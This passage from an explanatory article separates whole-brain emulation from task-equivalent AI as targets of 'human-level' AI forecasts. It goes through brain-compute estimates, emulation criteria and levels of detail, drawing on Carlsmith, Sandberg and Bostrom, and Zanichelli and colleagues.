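# Whole-brain emulation and task-equivalent AI as targets of "human-level" forecasts

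## What "human-level" leaves unspecified

A forecast of "human-level" artificial intelligence predicts when machines will match human beings in mental ability. One long-established method is to estimate how fast a computer would have to run to match the brain, then project when computers that fast will exist or become affordable. Even careful estimates of the required speed differ enormously. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, judged that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough. The figures in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from the University of Oxford, also start at 10^15 but rise past 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 as the model of the brain becomes more detailed.

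Much of the gap between the estimates for the human brain comes from researchers asking different questions. Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform the tasks the brain performs. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much it would take to run a working model of the brain itself, and they gave a separate answer for each level of detail because nobody knew which level would be enough.

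A forecaster can therefore have either of two targets in mind. One is whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the inner workings of a brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. In the basic version that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, engineers scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a model that, when run, behaves essentially as the original would. If the brain belonged to an accountant named Ruth Adler, a successful emulation could prepare a tax return because she can. It would also have her memories of school and tend to make the same mistakes she does.

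The other target is task-equivalent AI, a system that performs the cognitive tasks people can perform, by whatever means. If such a system took over Adler's job, it would prepare the returns and answer the clients' letters, but its internal workings would not need to resemble anyone's brain. Carlsmith's examples of such tasks include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average referee would, within a week. Carlsmith leaves out any aspect of consciousness or personal identity that goes beyond turning inputs into the right outputs.

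The two kinds of software are also made differently. An emulation is built from measurements of a brain, and a shortage of measurements can hold it back no matter how fast the computers are. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* makes this point about the "digital twin brain", a model that researchers build from one living person's brain data and update as new data arrive. Task-equivalent AI, as developers now build it, comes from training, in which a computer adjusts a program's internal numbers over very many examples or attempts until the program does the task well.

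### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Both kinds of estimate start from the same few facts about how brain cells signal to one another. Neurons do most of this signalling. A typical neuron has a main body, branches (dendrites) that mostly receive signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that sends them. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other charged particles different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump is called a spike, or action potential.

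The spike travels down the axon to its endings, which meet other neurons at synapses, where a very narrow gap separates the two cells. There the spike lets calcium into the ending, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the receiving cell. The receptors open further channels, pushing that cell's voltage up or down. Whether the cell fires depends on how many pushes arrive, from where, and how close together.

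Modellers often reduce the chemistry of a synapse to one number, the synaptic weight, which stands for the expected size and direction of the synapse's effect on the receiving neuron. Weights change with use, which is called synaptic plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for hours or days, and neuroscientists think the longer-lasting ones underlie learning and memory. One much-studied rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. The brain also grows new synapses and loses old ones. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) points out that a model without long-term plasticity cannot form new memories, though it may reproduce much of the brain's moment-to-moment activity.

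The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. About 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. Another 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, and the rest of the brain has fewer than a billion. The most precise synapse count, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex.

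Even the often-repeated figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that a sample that small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, points to an average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges barely overlap, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference.

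Firing rates are uncertain too. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, many of them from patients, often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the same study, Carlsmith considers an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second more plausible for the whole brain.

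The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate and then by some amount of computing per spike. Uncertainty about the neuron count changes the result by less than a factor of two, while uncertainty about synapses and firing rates together can change it by a factor of a few hundred. That is far too little to explain why estimates range from 10^15 to 10^25. The rest of the difference has to come from how much computing the estimator assigns to each spike, or from counting something other than spikes.

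There are many other things to count. Neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators, which spread beyond a single synapse and alter the activity of whole groups of cells. Some neurons connect directly through electrical junctions. The brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of these, the glia, may do more than maintenance. Every cell also contains the proteins and smaller molecules that make signalling possible. Neuroscientists do not know how much of this a model needs. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and found that their answers depended a good deal on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had had some success and wanted a strong reason to add anything, while others started from the full biological complexity and wanted a strong reason to leave anything out. The evidence is too thin to rule out either position,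 although a model that only has to do the accounts can leave out more than one that has to reproduce Ruth Adler.

### FLOP, FLOP/s, running and training

These estimates are usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. A V100, a specialised chip that cost roughly $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches 1.74 × 10^18.

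10^25 is ten orders of magnitude, or ten billion times, larger than 10^15. A computer just fast enough for the lower figure would need more than three hundred years to do one second's worth of computation at the higher one.

An estimate in FLOP/s states how many floating-point operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, or to model how the brain does it. It does not imply that the brain itself does floating-point arithmetic, which it almost certainly does not.

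That quantity is run-time compute, the speed a finished system needs in order to operate. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system. Because it is a total rather than a rate, its unit is the FLOP. Training can take far more operations than a single run because it involves running the system over and over. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played about five million games against itself during training.

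Language models have pushed the totals much higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain's performance, this training would take almost 16,000 years. Developers finish sooner by running very large numbers of chips at once, but they have also let training runs get longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to these longer runs.

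Total computation (FLOP) and computation rates (FLOP/s) are easy to confuse because they can have the same exponent. Meta's language model Llama-3 70B took just under 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation estimates, for simulating the chemistry of the brain's metabolism, is 10^25 FLOP/s. A computer running at that speed could repeat Llama-3 70B's entire training in about a second.

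Emulation also takes preparation. Someone has to turn scan images into a map of cells and connections, then adjust the model until its activity fits measurements from real brains. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this fitting can take a great deal of computing, but they found too little evidence to say how much, and their figures cover only running a finished emulation. A run-time figure therefore leaves out the preparation that either target requires.

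### Memory and bandwidth

Besides fast arithmetic, a computer also needs enough memory to hold the numbers it is working on and enough bandwidth to move them to its arithmetic units. If either falls short, those units sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that both are sufficient, and therefore warns against using the resulting estimates to judge whether an actual machine could match a brain.

In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, about the size of a human brain, on 27 processors. Storing the synaptic weights would have taken some 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so the program regenerated the connections each time it needed them. One second of simulated activity took fifty days. This method worked because the network did not have to match any particular brain. It would be little use for emulating a particular person, which would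 require preserving that person's actual connections. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same objection in general terms, calling the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation".

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain would need around 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Several chips together would have enough, but the links between them could become a bottleneck, since a spike in one part of the model may have to reach synapses stored on another chip. The brain largely avoids this traffic because its synapses both transmit signals and store information, as the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* notes, whereas a conventional computer separates the two functions.

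Peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over twenty years, that amounts to growth of roughly 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for the links. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that storing a detailed model of a human brain looked feasible within the foreseeable future, and that processing speed would be the more serious obstacle. In 2025, however, Zanichelli and colleagues identified memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware limits for brains of mammalian size. A forecast based only on the trend in FLOP/s may therefore give too early a date.

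### Why forecasters turned to the brain

Despite these uncertainties, the brain is an attractive starting point because, for most of the subject's history, it was the only known system with human abilities. Nobody could work out from theory how much computing it takes to hold a conversation or prove a theorem, but researchers could at least try to measure the brain, which does both. Two of the best-known forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, estimated the brain's computing power and projected when computers would match it.

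Hardware does nothing without software, and the right software might be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew of this objection and had further arguments against it. Machine learning has since made part of the difficulty measurable, because training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would have known how to write by hand. The computing power needed to train a system also depends on the computing power needed to run it, so a forecast can still use an estimate of the brain's computing power, but at an earlier step in the calculation.

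If the reasoning is sound, brain-based estimates for task-equivalent AI show that some amount of computing is enough, but a cleverly designed system might need much less. Carlsmith compares the situation to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one bridge there, made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, the builder might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough. The builder would not learn the smallest number that could work, since a better design might need far fewer. Emulation is more like building a replica of the steel bridge. The builder cannot save bricks by choosing a different design, and first has to decide how exact the replica must be.

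## Emulation, simulation and task equivalence defined

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern laptop run an unaltered 1980s video game by reproducing, step by step, what the old machine's processor and memory did. A programmer could instead write a new game that looks and plays the same. Sandberg and Bostrom base their definitions on this difference. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some suitable level of description.

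An emulator copies only part of the original system. A games emulator tracks the bits in the old machine's memory and leaves out the electronics that store them, because modelling those would be slow and add little. But it might need a detailed model of the circuit to reproduce an analogue video effect. Sandberg and Bostrom call whatever an emulation has to include its "relevant properties", and nobody knows the full list for the brain.

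Their argument that a computer could emulate a brain at all rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can compute any function that a physical system can compute. If the brain's activity is such a function, some program could reproduce it. The thesis does not guarantee that the program would run on any machine that engineers could build.

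### The definition in symbols

Sandberg and Bostrom give a stricter version in a footnote. A system has an internal state x(t) at step t. One rule, f, takes the current state and the inputs I and gives the next state. Another rule, g, turns the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X(t) and its own rules, F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

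The second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (The printed formula puts the tolerance on the difference between the two states, although the sentence around it is about outputs. Read literally, it would exclude simulations whose insides are quite unlike the original's, so the wording is the better guide.)

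Suppose a machine multiplies 7 by 6 through repeated addition, so that its memory holds 7, then 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. A second machine does the same in binary, holding 111, then 1110, then 10101, and so on. Each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and the same rule leads from each state to the next, so the second machine emulates the first. A third machine looks up the answer in a stored multiplication table. It also gives 42, but it doesn't go through states that correspond to the intermediate sums, so it only simulates the first machine.

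Applied strictly, the definition would probably exclude the brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies no longer behave alike, and even a system of three neurons can become chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard. People think and remember despite the noise in their brains, so if a model's errors are smaller than that noise, its behaviour should be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. An emulation of Ruth Adler, the accountant, could succeed even if it ordered a different lunch from hers that day, as long as she might have ordered the same one.

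The definition does not require anyone to understand how the brain produces its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a complete description of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment would be enough. They add that some understanding is necessary in practice, because researchers have to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) takes this idea further by proposing models that learn neural activity and behaviour jointly, and so capture the brain's causal pathways implicitly before any scientist can explain them. Whether that would work is an open empirical question. Zanichelli and colleagues give one reason for doubt, which is that recordings of undisturbed brain activity often fit more than one set of model parameters. A model could then reproduce the recorded activity but get its causes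 wrong. Experiments that switch particular neurons on or off would help researchers distinguish between the candidate models.

### The diary and the minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the 2008 distinction almost unchanged. They say an emulation implements the original's internal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, and so behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons".

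One example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the same trace that the writer's brain uses, or report that there was no such memory.

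The diary model in this example works unlike a brain and also has very little information to go on. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute its failure mainly to the lack of information, since a diary contains far too little to work out the state of the writer's brain. A model with a much fuller record of the writer's life might invent fewer memories while working no more like a brain. The example is therefore better evidence of the danger of sparse data than of the need to copy the brain's mechanism. A model that invents memories also fails to match the writer's outputs, so it is a poor simulation by the strict definition.

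Schons, who leads the same project, writes in the popular account *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that large language models in general are simulations too. Schons is more cautious when quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), calling them brain simulators "in a sense". The caution is justified because a general-purpose chatbot learns from text by a vast number of people, so there is no single brain whose outputs it could be matching.

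Task-equivalent AI does not have to simulate anyone. A program could do Adler's job by preparing correct returns and writing good enough letters to clients, even if the letters differed from the ones she would write. A simulation of her would have to do what she would do, including making the mistakes she tends to make, so a program that avoided those mistakes would do her job better but simulate her less accurately.

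A model also has to meet some minimum standard before it counts as an emulation. The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives five requirements for what the team calls a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of the synapses constrains its connections.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
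- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit with no branches.
- It operates at the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets these five requirements is a candidate for faithful emulation. Its degree of faithfulness is a separate, numerical measure of how well its predictions match the biological brain. A model with the right wiring but the wrong synaptic strengths could meet all five requirements and behave nothing like a person. The requirements also omit plasticity, so a minimal emulation of Adler might be unable to form new memories.

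Calling a brain model "whole" also requires a threshold. The project's full report counts a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% across 95% of the brain's volume. The difference could be important for a human brain because most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, so a model could leave out more than half of those in the cerebral cortex and still have 90% of the total. The volume condition guards against this because the cerebellum takes up only a small part of the brain.

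Schons notes that there is no official definition and proposes a more demanding one, "biologically faithful" emulation. This adds neurons with several compartments, non-neuronal cells, the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulator systems, and a virtual body. The two lists differ mainly in how much detail they require.

Other sources use these terms more loosely. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes a whole-brain emulation as a "mechanistic simulation" of the entire brain. A forecast that mentions brain simulation may therefore mean either emulation or simulation, and a reader has to check what the model must reproduce.

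### From parts list to personal identity

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out nine success criteria, ranging from an inventory of the brain's components to the survival of a particular person.

| Criterion | Name | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at a chosen size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution, three-dimensional scan of a brain |
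| 2 | Brain database | A database that combines the scan with the parts list |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that produces a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and capacity for learning |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
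| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a normally human job, and acceptance in that role |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind that the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Continuation of the original mind, either as the same person or as a survivor of that person |

Criteria 1a, 1b and 2 concern data, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not count meeting them as emulation. But they assume that the right data, at some level of detail, would be enough to achieve the higher criteria. This assumption depends on scale separation, which means that a model can leave out everything below a certain scale and still get the larger behaviour right. They conclude that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

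Criterion 4 describes a generic emulation, and criterion 5 an individual one. A generic emulation behaves and learns like a human being, but not like any particular person. An individual emulation has to resemble the original brain more closely than any other brain does. This comparative standard is rather weak on its own, because a copy of Adler could be closer to her than anyone else is and still seem wrong to her family. The requirement to keep most of her memories and skills is more demanding. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who know it should be able to recognise the emulation.

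They largely set aside the last three criteria as poorly understood and hard to test. Conscious experience (6b) assumes that different physical systems can have the same mental states. Personal identity (6c) is so contentious that even an exact material copy of a brain might not satisfy it. In their view, emulation up to and including 6a needs no strong metaphysical assumptions.

Unlike criteria 4 and 5, criterion 6a can be tested without looking inside the system. Suppose Adler's firm installs a program that prepares the returns, answers clients and deals with the tax office, and everyone involved accepts it in that role. The program then meets 6a for that job, whether its developers scanned a brain or trained it on a million old returns. Sandberg and Bostrom include 6a in a list of criteria for emulations, so they presumably assume the system is already an emulation, which the test itself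 cannot establish.

They also describe a harder version, a personalised Turing test, which the emulation passes if people who know the original person cannot tell its responses from that person's. This too is a test of behaviour, so a sufficiently good imitation could pass it.

A successful emulation also does not necessarily meet 6a. A perfect emulation of someone who cannot do accounts would fail as an accountant, and an emulation of Adler might fail because clients or regulators refused to deal with it. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how the criteria in the sixth group relate to one another or to criteria 4 and 5. A forecast that defines "human-level" as filling human jobs is a forecast of task performance, even if its author expects emulations to do the work.

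### Four meanings of the brain's FLOP/s

Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, and a "task-functional model" as a computational model that replicates a generic human brain's performance of tasks. These include every cognitive task the brain can perform, even ones people find trivial. The model does not have to match the best human performance at every task, and if a task needs a body, only the brain's contribution counts.

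The standard of performance varies by task. Carlsmith's referee only has to be average, but another example requires a perfect score within six hours on new problems from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest in which very few people have ever earned a perfect score. "Human-level" could refer to either standard.

Carlsmith concluded that the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain probably has no agreed meaning, although writers often mention it as if it were a single quantity. He had initially expected to find an agreed meaning, but instead sorted the candidate meanings into four groups.

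**Tasks alone.** The number could be the smallest amount of computing needed to perform the tasks by any method. This definition is simple and concerns performance directly, but, as with the brick bridge, studying the one known example cannot reveal the minimum. The minimum is also a poor guide to dates. Carlsmith imagines superintelligent aliens who could write the ideal program for today's computers, but their ability to do so would tell us little about when human engineers could do the same.

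**Tasks plus brain-likeness.** A definition could also require the system to resemble the brain. This makes neuroscience more relevant, but the definition must then specify how close the resemblance has to be. A model might divide the work between two hemispheres as the brain does but use completely unbrainlike shortcuts within each, or it might track every molecule. Carlsmith finds the same problem in a microprocessor playing the video game *Donkey Kong*. Playing the game "the way the chip does it" could mean reproducing the transistors, the logic gates or only the overall design, and each would take a different number of FLOP/s.

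One proposal, which Carlsmith credits to Nick Beckstead, is close to the 2008 footnote. It requires every state of the program to correspond to a brain state, and the steps between program states to mirror the steps between the corresponding brain states. This would rule out shortcuts within the hemispheres. Carlsmith worries that the result may still depend on which operations count as basic. In the multiplication example, looking up 42 skips several steps if the basic operation is addition, but not if it is multiplication.

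**Tasks plus findability.** The count could include only systems that a particular process could discover, such as present-day machine learning or a search resembling evolution. Carlsmith prefers to count the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to perform the tasks will use, because that figure is the most relevant to forecasting. Estimating it, though, requires predicting what researchers will build and with what data.

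**Analogies with computers.** The number of operations the brain performs per second depends on what counts as an operation, because the brain opens and closes many more ion channels each second than it sends spikes through synapses. A more promising measure is the number of FLOP/s needed for the most demanding useful task that an ideal programmer could get the brain to do. This measure requires a definition of programming a brain, which would presumably include teaching someone to read but not rebuilding their neurons.

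Carlsmith checks these definitions against a chip whose speed is known, the V100. A sound method should give the chip's actual speed, about 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating every transistor would take far more computation, so a brain estimate that includes the finest physical detail may likewise overstate the brain's capacity.

Carlsmith was not entirely satisfied with any of the four, and he does not claim that any number is uniquely equivalent to the brain. His study's best-known figure, 10^15, is probably enough to perform the brain's tasks by some method. It is also roughly the study's median estimate for a more brain-like system, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role of its counterpart in the brain.

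### Sorting the targets

Most of these targets differ in whether a system must match the brain's mechanism or only its behaviour, and in whether it must match people in general or one specific person. A successful emulation also matches behaviour, so the right-hand column below covers only systems that match behaviour but not mechanism.

| | Matched mechanism | Matched behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic person** | Generic emulation (criterion 4). *Hard case:* a newborn's emulated brain | Task-equivalent AI, including a task-functional model. *Hard cases:* a giant look-up table of good answers; a system expert at most jobs but poor at easy visual puzzles |
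| **Specific person** | Individual emulation (criterion 5). *Hard case:* an emulation running a hundred times too slowly | A language model trained on one person's diary. *Hard case:* a giant look-up table of that person's answers |

A giant look-up table would store a suitable response to every possible input. However well it performs, it belongs in the right-hand column for the same reason that the multiplication table does. Such a table could never exist, because covering every possible 100-character message of letters and spaces would take more than 10^143 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The case still matters for the definitions because looking up an answer takes almost no arithmetic, so with unlimited memory the FLOP/s required for any task would fall almost to zero. Carlsmith excludes this by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically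 abundant, and gives the look-up table as the example of unrealistic memory.

An emulated newborn would have the right mechanism but couldn't do anyone's job. Although the scan would come from a particular baby, the emulation would have few memories or skills to identify it as that baby, so it fits better in the generic row. To meet criterion 4, it would have to grow up, which would require working update rules and something like a body and a home. At normal speed, this would take as long as a human childhood, so the first newborn emulation could exist two decades before it could start work.

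The system that is expert at most jobs and poor at easy visual puzzles belongs with task-equivalent AI, but whether it is human-level depends on the test. It could satisfy the job requirement in criterion 6a many times over, provided the jobs did not involve such puzzles. It would not be a task-functional model, because a generic human brain can solve these puzzles. Two forecasters could therefore agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about whether their predictions had come true.

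Running an emulation slowly has the opposite effect, because it preserves the mechanism but reduces performance. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run at a different speed from the original, and their equations count steps rather than seconds. An emulation of Adler running at a hundredth of normal speed would still be an individual emulation, but it would take 25 days to complete the six-hour mathematics contest and almost two years to complete the review that Carlsmith allows a week for. Running it at full speed would need about a hundred times as many FLOP/s, so the speed requirement alone can add two orders of magnitude to an estimate.

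Common uses of "human-level" fall in different cells of the table. The generic-behaviour cell includes forecasts of when AI will do people's jobs or perform any cognitive task that people can, as well as most predictions about artificial general intelligence. It probably also includes Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts of when computers will equal the brain, although Carlsmith finds it unclear which meaning of equivalence they intended.

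Keeping a back-up copy of oneself, or achieving "digital immortality", requires an individual emulation. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative matches a specific person's behaviour. Researchers who want to test drugs on a digital brain need it to reproduce the brain's mechanism, but usually not that of a particular person's brain. The Allen Institute's report that human brain emulation is probably a few decades away applies to the left-hand column and can't be used to predict when machines will match people at work.

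For some purposes, it is harder to tell whether task equivalence is enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the hope that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking at a critical time. Matching a person's answers might be enough if clients only want their tax returns done, but not if the trust depends on the system reasoning as a person does.

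"Human-scale" often refers only to size, though it sounds like a synonym for "human-level". Schons describes a basic human-scale brain model that ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 120 times slower than real time. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation was human-scale in the same sense. Such models show how large a simulation computers can run. They do not belong in any of the four cells because they lack both a real brain's wiring and a person's abilities.

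## How much computing power it takes to emulate a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom considered eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list that John Fiala proposed at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, and estimated the FLOP/s for eight of them.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI | – |
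| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, and the links between them | – |
| 3. Analog network population model | The average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes, and the changing state of its synapses | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small sections of each neuron, called compartments | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment | 10^25 |
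| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins are inside the cell | 10^30 |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10^43 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | – |

Levels further down the list take more computing power but less understanding of the brain. Scientists know the basic mechanics of molecules much better than they know what a brain region computes. A model at level 10 could therefore rely on well-tested physics, if someone could supply an enormous list of molecules and their positions. A model at level 1 would need far less information, but that information would include things like the content of a person's thoughts, which nobody knows how to read from a scan.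 Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

### Lasers and turbulence

Any model that leaves out finer detail relies on scale separation, which means that larger-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking that detail. In a laser, for example, vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet a physicist can accurately predict how the laser's modes (the patterns in which its light oscillates) grow and decay without following any of the atoms. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep affecting large ones, so predicting the overall flow requires simulating the small eddies too.

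Nobody has shown which of these the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons could influence a sensory decision, so very small disturbances sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. That is a reason to doubt models that average over groups of neurons, but it doesn't show that a model needs to include anything smaller than a neuron. Sandberg argued in a later paper, which Carlsmith quotes, that brains sensitive to microscopic details would behave erratically. A model can therefore probably ignore details below some scale, but this argument doesn't establish what that scale is.

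One candidate for the cut-off is the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals and synaptic strength change might replace the detailed chemistry. Another lies between single molecules and concentrations, since a model could track the amount of each chemical and ignore where each molecule is. Sandberg and Bostrom think a cut-off above the neuron, at the small columns of cells that make up the cortex, is less likely.

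### The multiplication behind the 2008 figures

Each estimate is the product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = entities × FLOP per entity per step × steps per second

An entity is anything the program has to update, such as a connection or the concentration of one chemical in one compartment. The published inputs for the four levels that matter most to forecasts are as follows.

| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity per step | Steps per second | Product | Published figure |
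|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^13 connections between groups | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 4 | 10^15 connections between neurons | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| 5 | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| 6 | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

Carlsmith noticed that the published figure for level 4 is lower than the product of its inputs, which is 10^19. The lower figure is still cited, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of such estimates, repeats it uncorrected.

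Level 5 probably has a similar problem. Sandberg and Bostrom give its requirement as 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, but then multiply by 10,000 steps per second as if that were the figure for each step. A second has 1,000 milliseconds, so the stated figure comes to 10^6 FLOP/s per compartment and 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. A well-known count by Izhikevich also supports the per-millisecond reading. He found that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic equations for how ion channels produce a spike, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond. With both corrections, level 5 requires a hundred times as much computing power as level 4, compared with ten thousand times in the published table.

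The level 6 figure follows from its inputs, but 1,000 FLOP looks high for updating a single concentration. The level 5 estimate uses the same amount for all the electrical activity in a compartment. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable" and accepted rough values because a tenfold error moved their projected dates by only about five years.

Estimates for what sounds like the same level of detail can also differ enormously. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2018 that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. The 2008 figure for single molecules is more than ten trillion times higher, partly because it assumes 10^15 time steps per second. A model with longer steps needs proportionally less computing power.

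None of these figures includes a body or environment for the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete simulated body would need about 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment several times that. They treat both as negligible, which is right for level 4 and anything more detailed, but at level 3 the body and environment together could need nearly as much computing power as the brain.

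In an informal poll, most people at the 2007 workshop expected emulation to require a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, although later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, but thought a full account of ion channels and chemical signalling would probably require level 6 or lower.

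The poll is weak evidence. Carlsmith points to strong selection effects, since people who accept an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation probably find it more feasible than most neuroscientists do. The thirteen participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank for comments include an economist and several philosophers. Even if the consensus was right, the computing power estimates for levels 4 to 6 span a factor of about a million after the correction to level 4.

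### Point neurons and five-compartment neurons

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues made a narrower estimate of the hardware needed to run two specific models. The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are point neurons, meaning that the model ignores their physical shape. Each neuron's voltage rises with incoming signals, leaks away between them, and resets after reaching the threshold for a spike. Each spike through a synapse produces a response that rises and fades with a fixed shape.

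The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each. This is probably enough to capture some of the processing in dendrites. The model's synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each synapse has a pool of resources that runs down with use and then recovers, so its strength depends on its recent activity.

Both models omit neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, and neither could form new memories. A highly detailed model might also need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore warn against treating the more complex model as an upper limit.

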